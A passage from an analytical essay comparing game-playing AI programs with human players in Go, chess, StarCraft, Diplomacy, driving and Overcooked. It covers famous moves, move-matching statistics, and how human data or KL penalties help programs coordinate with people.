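Redmond went over the game carefully and by the next day was convinced that move 78 "didn't actually work" (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). A correct answer would have kept AlphaGo comfortably ahead, as KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) also shows. Lee's most admired move was therefore partly a trap, and AlphaGo, which had estimated only a small chance that he would play it, answered it incorrectly.

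A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* suggests that AlphaGo missed the answer to the wedge because the move's low prior had kept it out of most of the search, so few of its continuations had been examined when Lee played it. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's creators, was more cautious, telling the University of Toronto that it was hard to tell which weakness had led to the loss. If the forum explanation is right, AlphaGo's first error had a partly human origin, because its network was trained on human moves and gave a low probability to a wedge that Gu Li had not expected either.

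The later errors look much less human. The commentator David Ormerod described moves 87 to 101 as typical of programs that use this kind of tree search. These moves also fit a reward that counts only wins and losses, which makes all moves equal in a lost position. A human player would still try to keep the position difficult.

The same reward explains why AlphaGo sometimes gave away points while ahead, in moves that commentators took for mistakes. It chooses a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points.

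AlphaGo's move 58 in the fifth game is harder to classify. It began an exchange that simply killed a group of AlphaGo's own stones. Redmond wondered whether AlphaGo had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a long capturing sequence that people learn to recognise as a pattern. In *Game 5*, a commentary published by DeepMind, Fan calls the exchange foolish from a human point of view, but found that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances had barely changed. The dead stones later made a strong move possible elsewhere on the board. Redmond and Fan may both be right, since AlphaGo could have missed the squeeze and still judged correctly that it was doing well without those stones.

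### AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its chess is direct evidence of what training from scratch produces. Besides the long-term sacrifices for active pieces, Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) describes AlphaZero's habit of pushing a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, towards the enemy king. The advanced pawn takes squares away from the king and may still restrict it 30 moves later.

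AlphaZero's unusual play is clear in one game against the conventional engine Stockfish, which DeepMind published in December 2017. AlphaZero, playing White, was already a pawn down on move 19 when it left a knight next to Stockfish's king and moved a rook to a central file. The king took the knight. AlphaZero then advanced its rook's pawn two squares to open lines against the king. On move 26 it retreated its queen into the corner of the board, where it put pressure on the open file beside the king. The retreat looks like a beginner's move because a queen usually controls fewer squares from the corner.

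Stockfish had the extra material but could not use it. One of its knights stayed on its starting square until move 36, and one of its rooks never moved. AlphaZero captured that rook on move 39, twenty moves after giving up its own knight, and went on to win.

In 2017 Hassabis called AlphaZero's chess almost alien, citing a queen move into the corner. Yet a club player can follow the explanation above. Chess teachers have long taught that active pieces can be worth more than extra material, and Kasparov recognised the style as close to his own. AlphaZero takes the principle further than humans do and waits longer for the reward.

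AlphaZero's games also looked strange partly because people compared them with those of conventional chess engines. By 2017 players had spent two decades with engines that valued material highly and calculated concrete gains, so AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices shocked them. Its play seems much less foreign when compared with that of the attacking human players of the past.

### What players took from the programs

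People started using the new moves almost at once, which suggests that they could make some sense of them. Baker and Fan give several examples in their article, which DeepMind published in April 2017, 13 months after the Lee match.

The best-known example is the early 3-3 invasion. When the opponent has a stone near a corner, a player places a stone on the third line from each edge and takes the corner territory. Players knew the move but generally thought it unwise early in the game, because the standard continuation gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of that continuation. Its corner was slightly less secure, but the opponent got only moderate influence, and AlphaGo could still choose between two ways of protecting its stones later. At least one professional had already tried this in an official game.

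A second example comes from the "Magic Sword", a complicated family of joseki (standard sequences of moves in a corner). AlphaGo often chose a variation that gave its opponent a solid wall of stones, which most players would have refused to do. It then played as if the wall were worth less than it looked. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, used the variation in a tournament game and won.

These innovations change known sequences, sometimes by only a few moves. Baker and Fan could explain them in the usual terms of territory and influence, and they also mention that AlphaGo had learned modern joseki from its human training data and usually followed them.

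Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect on professional play as a whole in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They took 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman Go program estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after its own choice of move. The researchers judged a decision to be better when the gap between these estimates was smaller. The comparison used 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per human move.

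Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. New moves, meaning those that nobody in the earlier records had played, also became more common and more strongly associated with good decisions.

The study's scale makes it hard to attribute the change to a few fashionable openings. But the study used a Go program to rate play, so a professional who memorises an opening that a program often plays will score better without necessarily understanding it. The opening will also count as new if no human had played it before. The study therefore shows that people could adopt the programs' moves at the highest level, but it cannot separate understanding from imitation. Without a comparison group, it also cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI.

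The new openings may be of little value to most players. KataGo's developer notes that slight opening advantages matter in games between top programs but are outweighed by the larger errors in human games. He suspects that people gained more from a program that quickly and reliably identifies their mistakes.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Ten years after the Lee match, a Korean event tested how much professionals had improved. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, aged 26 and ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

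KataGo opened the second game with one of the long, intricate joseki that programs have introduced since AlphaGo. A single wrong move in one can ruin a position. Shin played more than 50 moves of it without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and by the end a quarter of the board was settled. This helped Shin, who had a head start and so wanted fewer complications. He is nicknamed "Shin-telligence" because people find his style close to a program's.

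Shin relied on calculation as well as memory to win. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting, but when a battle broke out in the centre, he checked his clock, saw that he had time to calculate, and secured his advantage by cutting KataGo's large group in two with move 102. This fits what KataGo's developer has described: programs judge quiet positions far better than people do, but top professionals can still sometimes outcalculate them in sharp fights.

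After the third game, Shin told The Korea Times that KataGo's weakness was being too perfect: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." A human who is losing may try a dubious move and hope the opponent goes wrong. Self-play is a likely reason KataGo doesn't, because a program trained against copies of itself evaluates such a move on the assumption that the opponent will find the refutation. This difference from human play shows more in KataGo's behavior over a whole game than in any single move.

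The result does not mean that people have caught up. Because of the handicap, Shin began the third game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, but KataGo still cut his lead from 18.5 points to 11.5. In the second game it recovered more than 13 points. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Still, some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, and the commentator Park Jung-sang believed even three would have been difficult without a decade of training with AI.

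### How much the famous moves can tell us

AlphaGo played 517 moves in its five games against Lee, and most of the discussion since has been about one of them. People remember moves that surprise them, so a collection of famous moves will make any program look strange. Such a collection can't be used to estimate how often the program plays as a person would.

Fan's commentary on the fifth game also shows that AlphaGo often favoured conventional moves. It recommended a normal extension where Lee had tried something sharper, and the usual corner invasion where Lee had avoided it. In another position it favoured the same move as many professionals. One of its preferred joseki gave the opponent the corner in exchange for influence over the centre, a trade that the great twentieth-century player Go Seigen had also thought favourable. According to Fortune (2017), Ke Jie, who lost to a later version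 that year, said that the 2016 AlphaGo played much as humans do. To find out how typical such agreement is, one would have to count how often it occurs across many ordinary positions.

Professionals also came to understand some of the moves that had surprised them. Move 40 of the fifth game astonished them, but Fan writes that "having seen it, we all agreed it was the right one." He explains that it loosely connected AlphaGo's groups on the left and right, limited Black at the top and began to enclose the centre. Nobody had proposed the move, although players already chose moves for these reasons. The 3-3 invasion took players longer to explain, but they did so within about a year.

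Move 37 is harder to explain. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can usefully put it into words, because no crucial tactic lies behind it. To choose it, a player has to feel that the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. He also thinks that strong professionals play surprising moves by the same sort of intuition, and that today's players have better instincts for such positions because they have practised with programs. If so, people can learn to use a strategy without being able to say why it works. Such a strategy is less intelligible than move 40, which Fan explained, but it is not incomprehensible.

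AlphaGo and human players may differ more in how they judge a whole game, which a selection of strange moves would not show. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high from about the halfway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

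Professionals have successfully learned from the programs, which makes it harder to measure how much human and machine strategies resemble each other. When Shin Jin-seo follows an AI joseki for 50 moves, he and KataGo agree almost perfectly, but only because people have spent ten years copying programs. A fair test of whether reinforcement learning arrives at human strategies by itself has to compare the programs with games people played before AlphaGo.

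## Training with and without human games: measured agreement with human moves

DeepMind ran a test of this kind while developing AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues trained two networks of identical design for three days each. One learned to predict moves in games from KGS, an internet Go server whose players are mostly amateurs, and the other learned only from self-play. The researchers then counted how often each network's first choice matched the move played in a separate collection of professional games. The professionals in those games could not yet have copied AlphaGo Zero. The researchers also tested a larger network trained by self-play.

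| Network | Training time | Professionals' moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks of layers | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play network matched professionals' moves less often but made the stronger player. With search added to both, the human-trained player was better at first, but the self-play player overtook it within 24 hours of training. The paper plots the human-trained player's rating without giving a number. For scale, the full 40-block AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and 4,858 for Master.

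Silver and colleagues took the result as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may play in a qualitatively different way from humans. But the gap between the two 20-block networks is only about five percentage points. The human-trained network's agreement fell by more than that between amateur games, where it matched 60.4% of moves, and professional ones. Agreement also did not fall as self-play went on. The network started with random weights, so it must have begun near chance, and the larger network, trained for 40 days, matched professionals slightly more often than the smaller one. These figures therefore don't show that self-play leads away from human moves once a program is strong enough.

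Surprisingly, the network that had never seen a human game was better at predicting the winner, as the last column of the table shows. Both kinds of network did better than calling every game even, which would score 0.25. A sentence in the paper's main text gives the opposite result from the paper's own table. This comparison is less clean than the one for moves, because the developers gave winner prediction very little weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising results.

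### What self-play rediscovered

AlphaGo Zero's play developed much as a human student's might. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play made some use of life and death, influence and territory. By 70 hours, its games were balanced and involved several fights at once.

AlphaGo Zero also found five corner sequences that professionals commonly play. After 10 hours of training, the corner move it played most often was a weak one. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was a 3-3 invasion familiar to professionals, which is much stronger evidence than a single appearance in millions of games. It later replaced that version with a variation that professionals had not known. Self-play therefore led the program to human theory, and it kept a good deal of that theory while replacing some of it.

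Ladders are the exception to this order. A ladder starts when an attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The group extends and gains a second liberty, the attacker takes one away, and the chase zigzags across the board. If the group reaches the edge, it dies. If it first meets a stone of its own colour, it usually escapes. A beginner can learn this in one lesson because the same step repeats, so you can look along the diagonal and see what lies at the end.

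Silver and colleagues were surprised by how late in training AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, capturing chases that can run across the whole board. They don't explain the delay, but the network's design suggests a reason. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so a stone fifteen lines away can affect how the network evaluates a group only after at least fifteen layers. The search also has to follow the chase for dozens of moves before the result is clear, and early in training the network's priors are too poor to guide it. A program can therefore struggle to learn a concept that people pick up easily, even if it eventually learns the same concept, so its skill at what people find difficult is a poor guide to its skill at what they find simple.

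### What 50% agreement means

AlphaGo Zero's smaller network matched professionals' moves about half the time, which is 140 times as often as random play would. According to *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), a position from the middle of a Go game has about 296 legal points, so a random move has about a 0.35% chance of matching the professional's.

No program could match every human move, because people choose different moves in the same position. Suppose that in some position half of professionals would play A, 30% would play B and 20% would play C. A program that always played A would match a professional's move 50% of the time, the highest rate possible. Two professionals chosen at random would match each other only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

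Nobody knows the highest rate at which a program could match human moves in Go, but imitation models give a rough estimate. Jacob and colleagues' best model, trained on professional games to predict their moves, matched 58.5% of moves in games from 2015 and 2016. The comparison is loose because DeepMind used different test games, but it suggests that most of AlphaGo Zero's disagreement with professionals comes from moves that even a model trained to imitate them fails to predict, and that about seven to ten percentage points are left for real differences between the program and people.

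In many positions one move is obviously best, such as recapturing a piece in chess, and any competent player will find it. Matching humans in these positions shows that a program is competent but is little evidence that it has a human style. Kleinberg and his co-authors found that every chess program they tested matched humans more often as the gap between the best and second-best moves grew.

In a blog post that readers were discussing in March 2018, Gavin Leech used DeepMind's graph to argue that professional Go players choose a suboptimal move at least half the time. He reasoned that AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and disagrees with professionals on half of their moves. Because Go has few rules and gives quick, objective feedback, he considered it an excellent game for human learning. He therefore expected experts in more complex fields to make suboptimal decisions at least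 half the time too.

I think the argument fails early on.

AlphaGo Zero is superhuman when it uses search, but DeepMind measured how often the network alone agreed with human moves. Without search, even the 40-block network rated a little below the 2015 AlphaGo and far below the version that beat Lee Sedol. When that network and a top professional disagree, the professional may well be right.

The inference would fail even for a superhuman player, because two different moves can be equally good. Kleinberg and his co-authors compared the conventional chess engine Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play in the same way as AlphaZero. The strongest versions they tested chose the same move in only 47% of positions. By Leech's reasoning, the weaker engine must be playing suboptimally more than half the time, just because the stronger one would have moved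 differently.

Leech himself also pointed out that the argument treats a game as a set of independent moves. A professional may pass over a program's choice because it doesn't fit their own equally good plan. Professionals make many mistakes, as their handicap games against KataGo show, but we can't determine how many by counting their disagreements with a program.

### Chess engines and players of different strengths

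Kleinberg and his co-authors started the Maia project, which has far more data than DeepMind had. They took games from the online chess site Lichess and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each group. They left out opening moves, which people memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Limiting how far it looked ahead made it weaker but not more like a weak human, since the strongest version was the best predictor for players of almost every level. Leela's highest match rate rose from 26% for an early, weak version to 46% for the strongest. The human-trained Maia models reached peak match rates of between 51% and 53%, each when predicting players near the level of those it had learned from.

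In this test, more self-play brought Leela closer to human moves. But *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later compared three Leela versions of very different strengths, and all three matched human moves about 44% of the time. The simplest explanation for both results is that agreement rises while a program is learning to play sensibly and then levels off. The strongest versions did not diverge sharply from human play in either test.

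Tang and colleagues' results also show how much depends on which humans we use for the comparison:

| Players' Lichess rating | Stockfish (strongest tested) | Leela (strongest tested) | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.9% |

Both engines match the moves of stronger players more often. Leela trails Maia-2, the dedicated imitator, by almost 12 points on the weakest group and by 6 on the strongest. The gap may narrow partly because Maia-2 puts all the strongest players into one group and so may imitate them less precisely. But a narrowing gap is also what we would expect if people and programs are both moving towards good moves, and it fits the small gap that DeepMind found with Go professionals.

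Leela was trained without human games, yet in Kleinberg's study its strongest version agreed more often with an imitation of good amateurs than with another top engine. It chose the same move as the Maia model of 1900-rated players in 63% of positions, and the same move as Stockfish in 47%. Leela and Maia have similar networks, which probably explains some of this. Maia also predicts the most typical human move, without any one player's quirks, and Leela seems to agree with that move more often than with the moves individual people play.

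### Newer models that imitate people

Models trained to imitate humans have improved slowly since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves in a large set of fast online games. On the same games, a 2025 model called Allie matched 55.9%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7%, more than both older Maias, though it had the advantage of being given the earlier moves of the game.

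Monroe and colleagues also trained a larger version of their network on games that Leela had played against itself, rather than on human games. With this network, Leela won several computer tournaments whose entrants included Stockfish. The same basic design can therefore produce the best available imitator of ordinary players or part of a world-class engine, depending on whose games it learns from.

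*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, November 2026) improved slightly on Maia-3 by giving its model the players' clock times. The model matched 57.9% of human moves, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3, under Maia-3's test conditions. For Go, the KataGo project now has a network that learned from human games and can imitate players of a given rank or professionals of a given year. *Matilda* (2026) uses this network to guide a search towards human moves.

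Adding search can make a program's moves either more or less like human ones. Kleinberg and his co-authors found that it lowered Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 points. Jacob and colleagues got the opposite result by adjusting the constant c, which sets how closely the search stays to the human model. For players rated around 1900, the model alone matched 53.2% of moves. Search raised that to 54.3% with c at 2, but lowered it to 52.4% with c at 0.5. They found the same pattern in Go.

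Programs that only imitate human moves tend to play worse than the strong players they copy. A little search corrects this weakness, since people look ahead too. With some settings, a program with search beat the same model without it in more than 90% of games and predicted human moves better. Past a certain point, the search starts finding moves that people would not. A modest push towards winning can therefore make a human-trained program more human-like, but a stronger one can undo the gain. Researchers have used the same idea to build programs that cooperate with people in Diplomacy.

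### StarCraft without human examples

AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, but that doesn't hold everywhere. AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army while fighting in real time. The full program reached a level above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested what human data contributed by adding it in stages, in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up:

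| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for drifting from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never does anything scores zero, and the game's easiest built-in opponent, "Very Easy", scores 418. Reinforcement learning without human data produced a program weaker than that opponent.

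Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. A program that has learned to fight with ground units might do better with aircraft, but only if it builds them in the right order and handles them well over thousands of steps. Its first clumsy attempts lose games, so training discourages the strategy before the program can gradually learn to use it well.

Go is easier to learn from scratch than StarCraft II. Even random play produces a winner, and AlphaGo Zero's search can test a neglected move before playing it. AlphaStar has no such search and must choose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Training on human games exposes it to strategies that it would be very unlikely to find by accident.

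The table also shows that a human starting point is not enough. Reinforcement learning from the imitator added just 84 points to imitation alone, while the penalty for drifting from human play added another 380. The penalty kept the program trying a range of human strategies as it trained. These experiments had a limited training budget, so they don't rule out self-play from scratch in StarCraft, but they show why developers might keep a program close to human play just to make it stronger.

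### Mistakes, variety and reasons

Move-matching accuracy gives every move the same weight, so a program can score highly even if it differs from the human on the move that decided the game. If a Go player makes 75 moves and loses because of one blunder, a program that matches the other 74 and avoids the blunder scores almost 99%.

Dziwniel and Lu point out that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's mistakes are human-like. They trained two versions of a smaller model, one with access to the clock and one without, and the two differed by only 0.7 points in overall accuracy. In positions where players had almost run out of time, humans blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with clock access on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers changed the first model's clock input to indicate plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions dropped to 9.0%.

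A more faithful imitation can score lower on move-matching accuracy. Suppose a player chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A model that always plays A matches 60% of the player's moves, but one that also plays A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches only 52%. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found a similar conflict when modelling 16 former world champions. Adding a small search lowered the models' accuracy but brought their style closer to the champions' on a measure that compares whole distributions.

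Matching moves also don't show that the player and the program chose them for the same reason. A professional Go player may defend a group because she counts only one eye, while a program may defend it because similar shapes tended to lose in self-play. Their moves will match until they reach a position where the shape looks safe but the group lacks a second eye, and ordinary games may contain very few such positions.

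## Games played with human partners

A program can beat people at Go without sharing their conventions, but it can't cooperate with them that way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference with two small games in which a program moves first and a person second. In both, the program expects the person to play perfectly. In the competitive game, it takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 because the person replies badly. In the cooperative game, where both players want the same total, it takes the branch that could earn 8, but the person again replies badly and they get 1, the worst possible result. Expecting perfect play is safe against an opponent, whose mistakes can only help the program, but risky with a partner, whose mistakes can lower the shared score.

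A partnership can fail even when the person makes no mistake if the program relies on a private code. Carroll and colleagues mention an example from Hanabi, in which the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

More self-play doesn't fix a program's trouble cooperating with unfamiliar partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that competing copies of a program keep meeting new situations because they keep earning rewards for exploiting each other. Cooperating copies have no such pressure to leave a convention that works.

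### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's. Support works only if it matches exactly what the other unit does, so allies have to arrive at the same plan. In the "no-press" version, which the studies here use, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their orders.

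In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is a zero-sum game like Go. Top players of this version could practise against DORA without limit before the official games. DORA still won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Its overall score, corrected for luck, was 78%, which is clearly superhuman.

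The researchers then used the same method for the seven-player game and put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the single copy would score about 14.3%, or one seventh. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
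| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot does so badly among six DORAs that DORA cannot simply be weak, but DORA does worse among six SearchBots than a simply strong player would. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within a set of conventions very different from human ones.

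The two DORA runs used the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. DORA's conventions therefore seem to have been largely specific to one training run, rather than part of a general style that all such programs would share. The test probably exaggerates how incompatible the runs were, because six copies of one program can cooperate smoothly with each other at the seventh player's expense.

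### Keeping self-play close to people

In their 2022 follow-up, Bakhtin and colleagues found that starting self-play from a model that imitated people helped, but without a penalty the program still got worse at predicting human moves as training continued. In Go, by contrast, longer self-play had not reduced AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professionals. In a mixed population of Diplomacy programs, the program that drifted freely scored 15%, while a version that kept its original, human-trained network for proposing moves during self-play scored 20%.

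Jacob and colleagues had already added a KL penalty to the search, which kept its choices close to those of a policy that imitated people. In Diplomacy, the resulting program predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played much better. In Hanabi, a similar penalty greatly raised scores, and the program predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did.

Bakhtin and colleagues kept a penalty for departing from human play throughout self-play and called the resulting program Diplodocus. They varied the weight of the penalty, so some simulated players stuck closely to human habits and others mostly pursued reward. In real games, Diplodocus assumed the other players came from this mixture, but after the first turn it used a weight of only 0.0001 for itself.

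The KL formula shows how small that weight is. Suppose one set of orders has an expected score one percentage point higher than another's. With a weight of 0.1, the higher score multiplies the odds of choosing those orders by only 1.1, compared with 2.7 for a weight of 0.01 and more than 10⁴³ for a weight of 0.0001. The penalty therefore hardly restrains Diplodocus's final choice among the orders it considers. Its main effect is to make the program's predictions of other players more realistic and to give it practice in the positions that people's habits lead to.

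Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of weights, scored 28% and 29% in the mixed population. Both then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. These are some of the results among the 43 players, human or machine, who played at least five games:

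| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot, trained to play among imitators of people | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but it played at least at expert level. DORA scored close to the one-seventh average, so it could compete with people, but this was a surprisingly weak result for a method that had beaten top players in the two-player game.

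Three expert players also judged games without knowing which program was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one considered Diplodocus-Low very weak. One wrote that DORA "has a habit of annoying many players and doing badly as a result." The same expert found Diplodocus-Low very human-like, but noticed that it sometimes made stronger plays than a person would, which nobody would expect from a human player.

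### Half an hour of human driving

Drivers also have to anticipate each other without talking. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained programs in a simulator built from nine-second recordings of real traffic. A simulated car earned a reward only for reaching its destination, and it was removed from the simulation if it crashed or went off the road. The reward didn't depend on which side of the road the car drove on or how much distance it kept.

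Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained one driving program by self-play alone and another by self-play with a small KL penalty for departing from a model that imitated just 30 minutes of human driving. They tested each program in 10,000 new scenes, either with copies of itself driving all the other cars or as a single car among recordings of human drivers.

| Program | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded humans | Reached destination among recorded humans |
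|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

With the penalty, the program collided with recorded humans about half as often as one trained by plain self-play. It collided no less often than the pure imitator, but it reached its destination far more often.

The program trained with the penalty also drove more like a person. In the 200 training scenes, its average distance from the human driver's path was 0.54, compared with 1.32 for plain self-play, and its average error in matching the driver's speed was 1.82, compared with 5.07. Among copies of itself, it still reached its destination about as often as plain self-play. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched a sample of scenes and saw that it kept more distance from other cars. A program that practises only with copies can drive very close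 to them, because they react exactly as it does.

The main weakness of this test is that recorded drivers can't brake or swerve in response to the program. Some of the collisions would not happen with live drivers, while other problems might appear only when drivers can respond.

### Cooking together

Carroll and colleagues studied purely cooperative play in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. The researchers used five small kitchens, each with its own coordination problem. In one, the cooks share a ring-shaped corridor and have to avoid meeting head-on.

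Researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two programs to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the recordings. One imitator served as a practice partner for a reinforcement learning program. The other stood in for a human when the researchers tested that program and two kinds that had never seen human play, one trained by self-play and the other in a small population of programs.

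The self-play programs did extremely well with copies of themselves. With the stand-in human, their scores dropped sharply, and they struggled to match even a program that only imitated people. The program that had practised with an imitator did better than both. Part of the drop came from the stand-in human being a weaker cook, but a program trained with that exact partner scored much higher, so the self-play programs could have done better with it.

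Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that learned nothing and calculated a nearly optimal plan for both cooks. It failed in the same way because it chose its moves as if its partner would follow the plan, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the failure.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of program in all five kitchens. The program that had practised with an imitator scored higher than the self-play and population programs in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of those two in the other kitchens. In some kitchens, it and its human partner scored higher than two people playing together.

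The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, probably because people learned to work around the programs. The researchers had excluded 41 games, mostly because the participants were testing or obstructing the program instead of cooperating. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance, though the advantage over population training remained.

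In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs usually played as if everyone would go in one particular direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

The first failure looks like a clash of conventions, but the second may show only that a program can't handle a situation it hasn't practised. *OvercookedV2* (2025) presents evidence that the second problem matters more in these kitchens. Training programs on a wider range of game states nearly closed the gap between their scores with copies of themselves and their scores with separately trained partners. The paper concludes that *Overcooked* is an inadequate test of coordination with strangers. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation unlikely,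 but suggested checking it by training one program on many kitchens.

### Learning to cooperate without human data

Several methods now train programs to play well with people without using data from human games. One is Hu and colleagues' other-play, which raised scores with human partners in preliminary Hanabi tests. During training, it shuffles labels that the rules treat as interchangeable, such as card colours, separately for each partner. A private code based on "red" then fails because the partner may see a different colour. But other-play can't teach a program which side of the road people drive on, because the two sides are mirror images and nothing in the rules favours the human choice.

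Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried a different approach, called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 programs separately by self-play, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
3. Freeze all these versions and train a new program to work well with every one of them.

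In a study with 114 people, the new program scored higher than both a program trained by self-play and one that had practised with an imitator of humans, as in Carroll and colleagues' method. People also strongly preferred it as a partner. The program needed the less skilled versions in its training because people vary in skill as well as in their conventions. Without those versions, its average with a model of human play fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7.

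Even a varied group of training partners can lack a preference that some people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves to make than onion soup. Self-play partners all learn to make onion soup, so a program trained with them spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomato.

Researchers can also deliberately seek out different conventions when training a program. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that in the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi, which was trained this way, scored significantly above 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner. The ordinary self-play convention worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

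Jha and colleagues followed up Carroll and colleagues' suggestion about training in many kitchens. They trained a program only with copies of itself, but in kitchens drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. It worked with 80 people, 40 in each of two kitchens that were new to it, and scored higher than a Fictitious Co-Play program trained in those two kitchens. E3T, another method without human data, adds randomness to the partner during self-play. It scored higher still, but had also trained in those kitchens. People rated the program trained in many kitchens as the better partner, and it bumped into them less often. Keeping out of other people's way is useful in almost any kitchen, so varied training can teach it without human examples.

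Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that training in varied settings alone doesn't always prevent private conventions. In a simple game where two players must choose the same goal, a program trained this way earned about half as much with new partners in new settings as one that had also practised with varied partners. Their method, CECP, which combines both kinds of variety, outperformed five other methods in *Overcooked* with 73 human partners, who found it more adaptable and less frustrating. None of the other methods had learned from human data, so the study doesn't show whether such data would have helped further.

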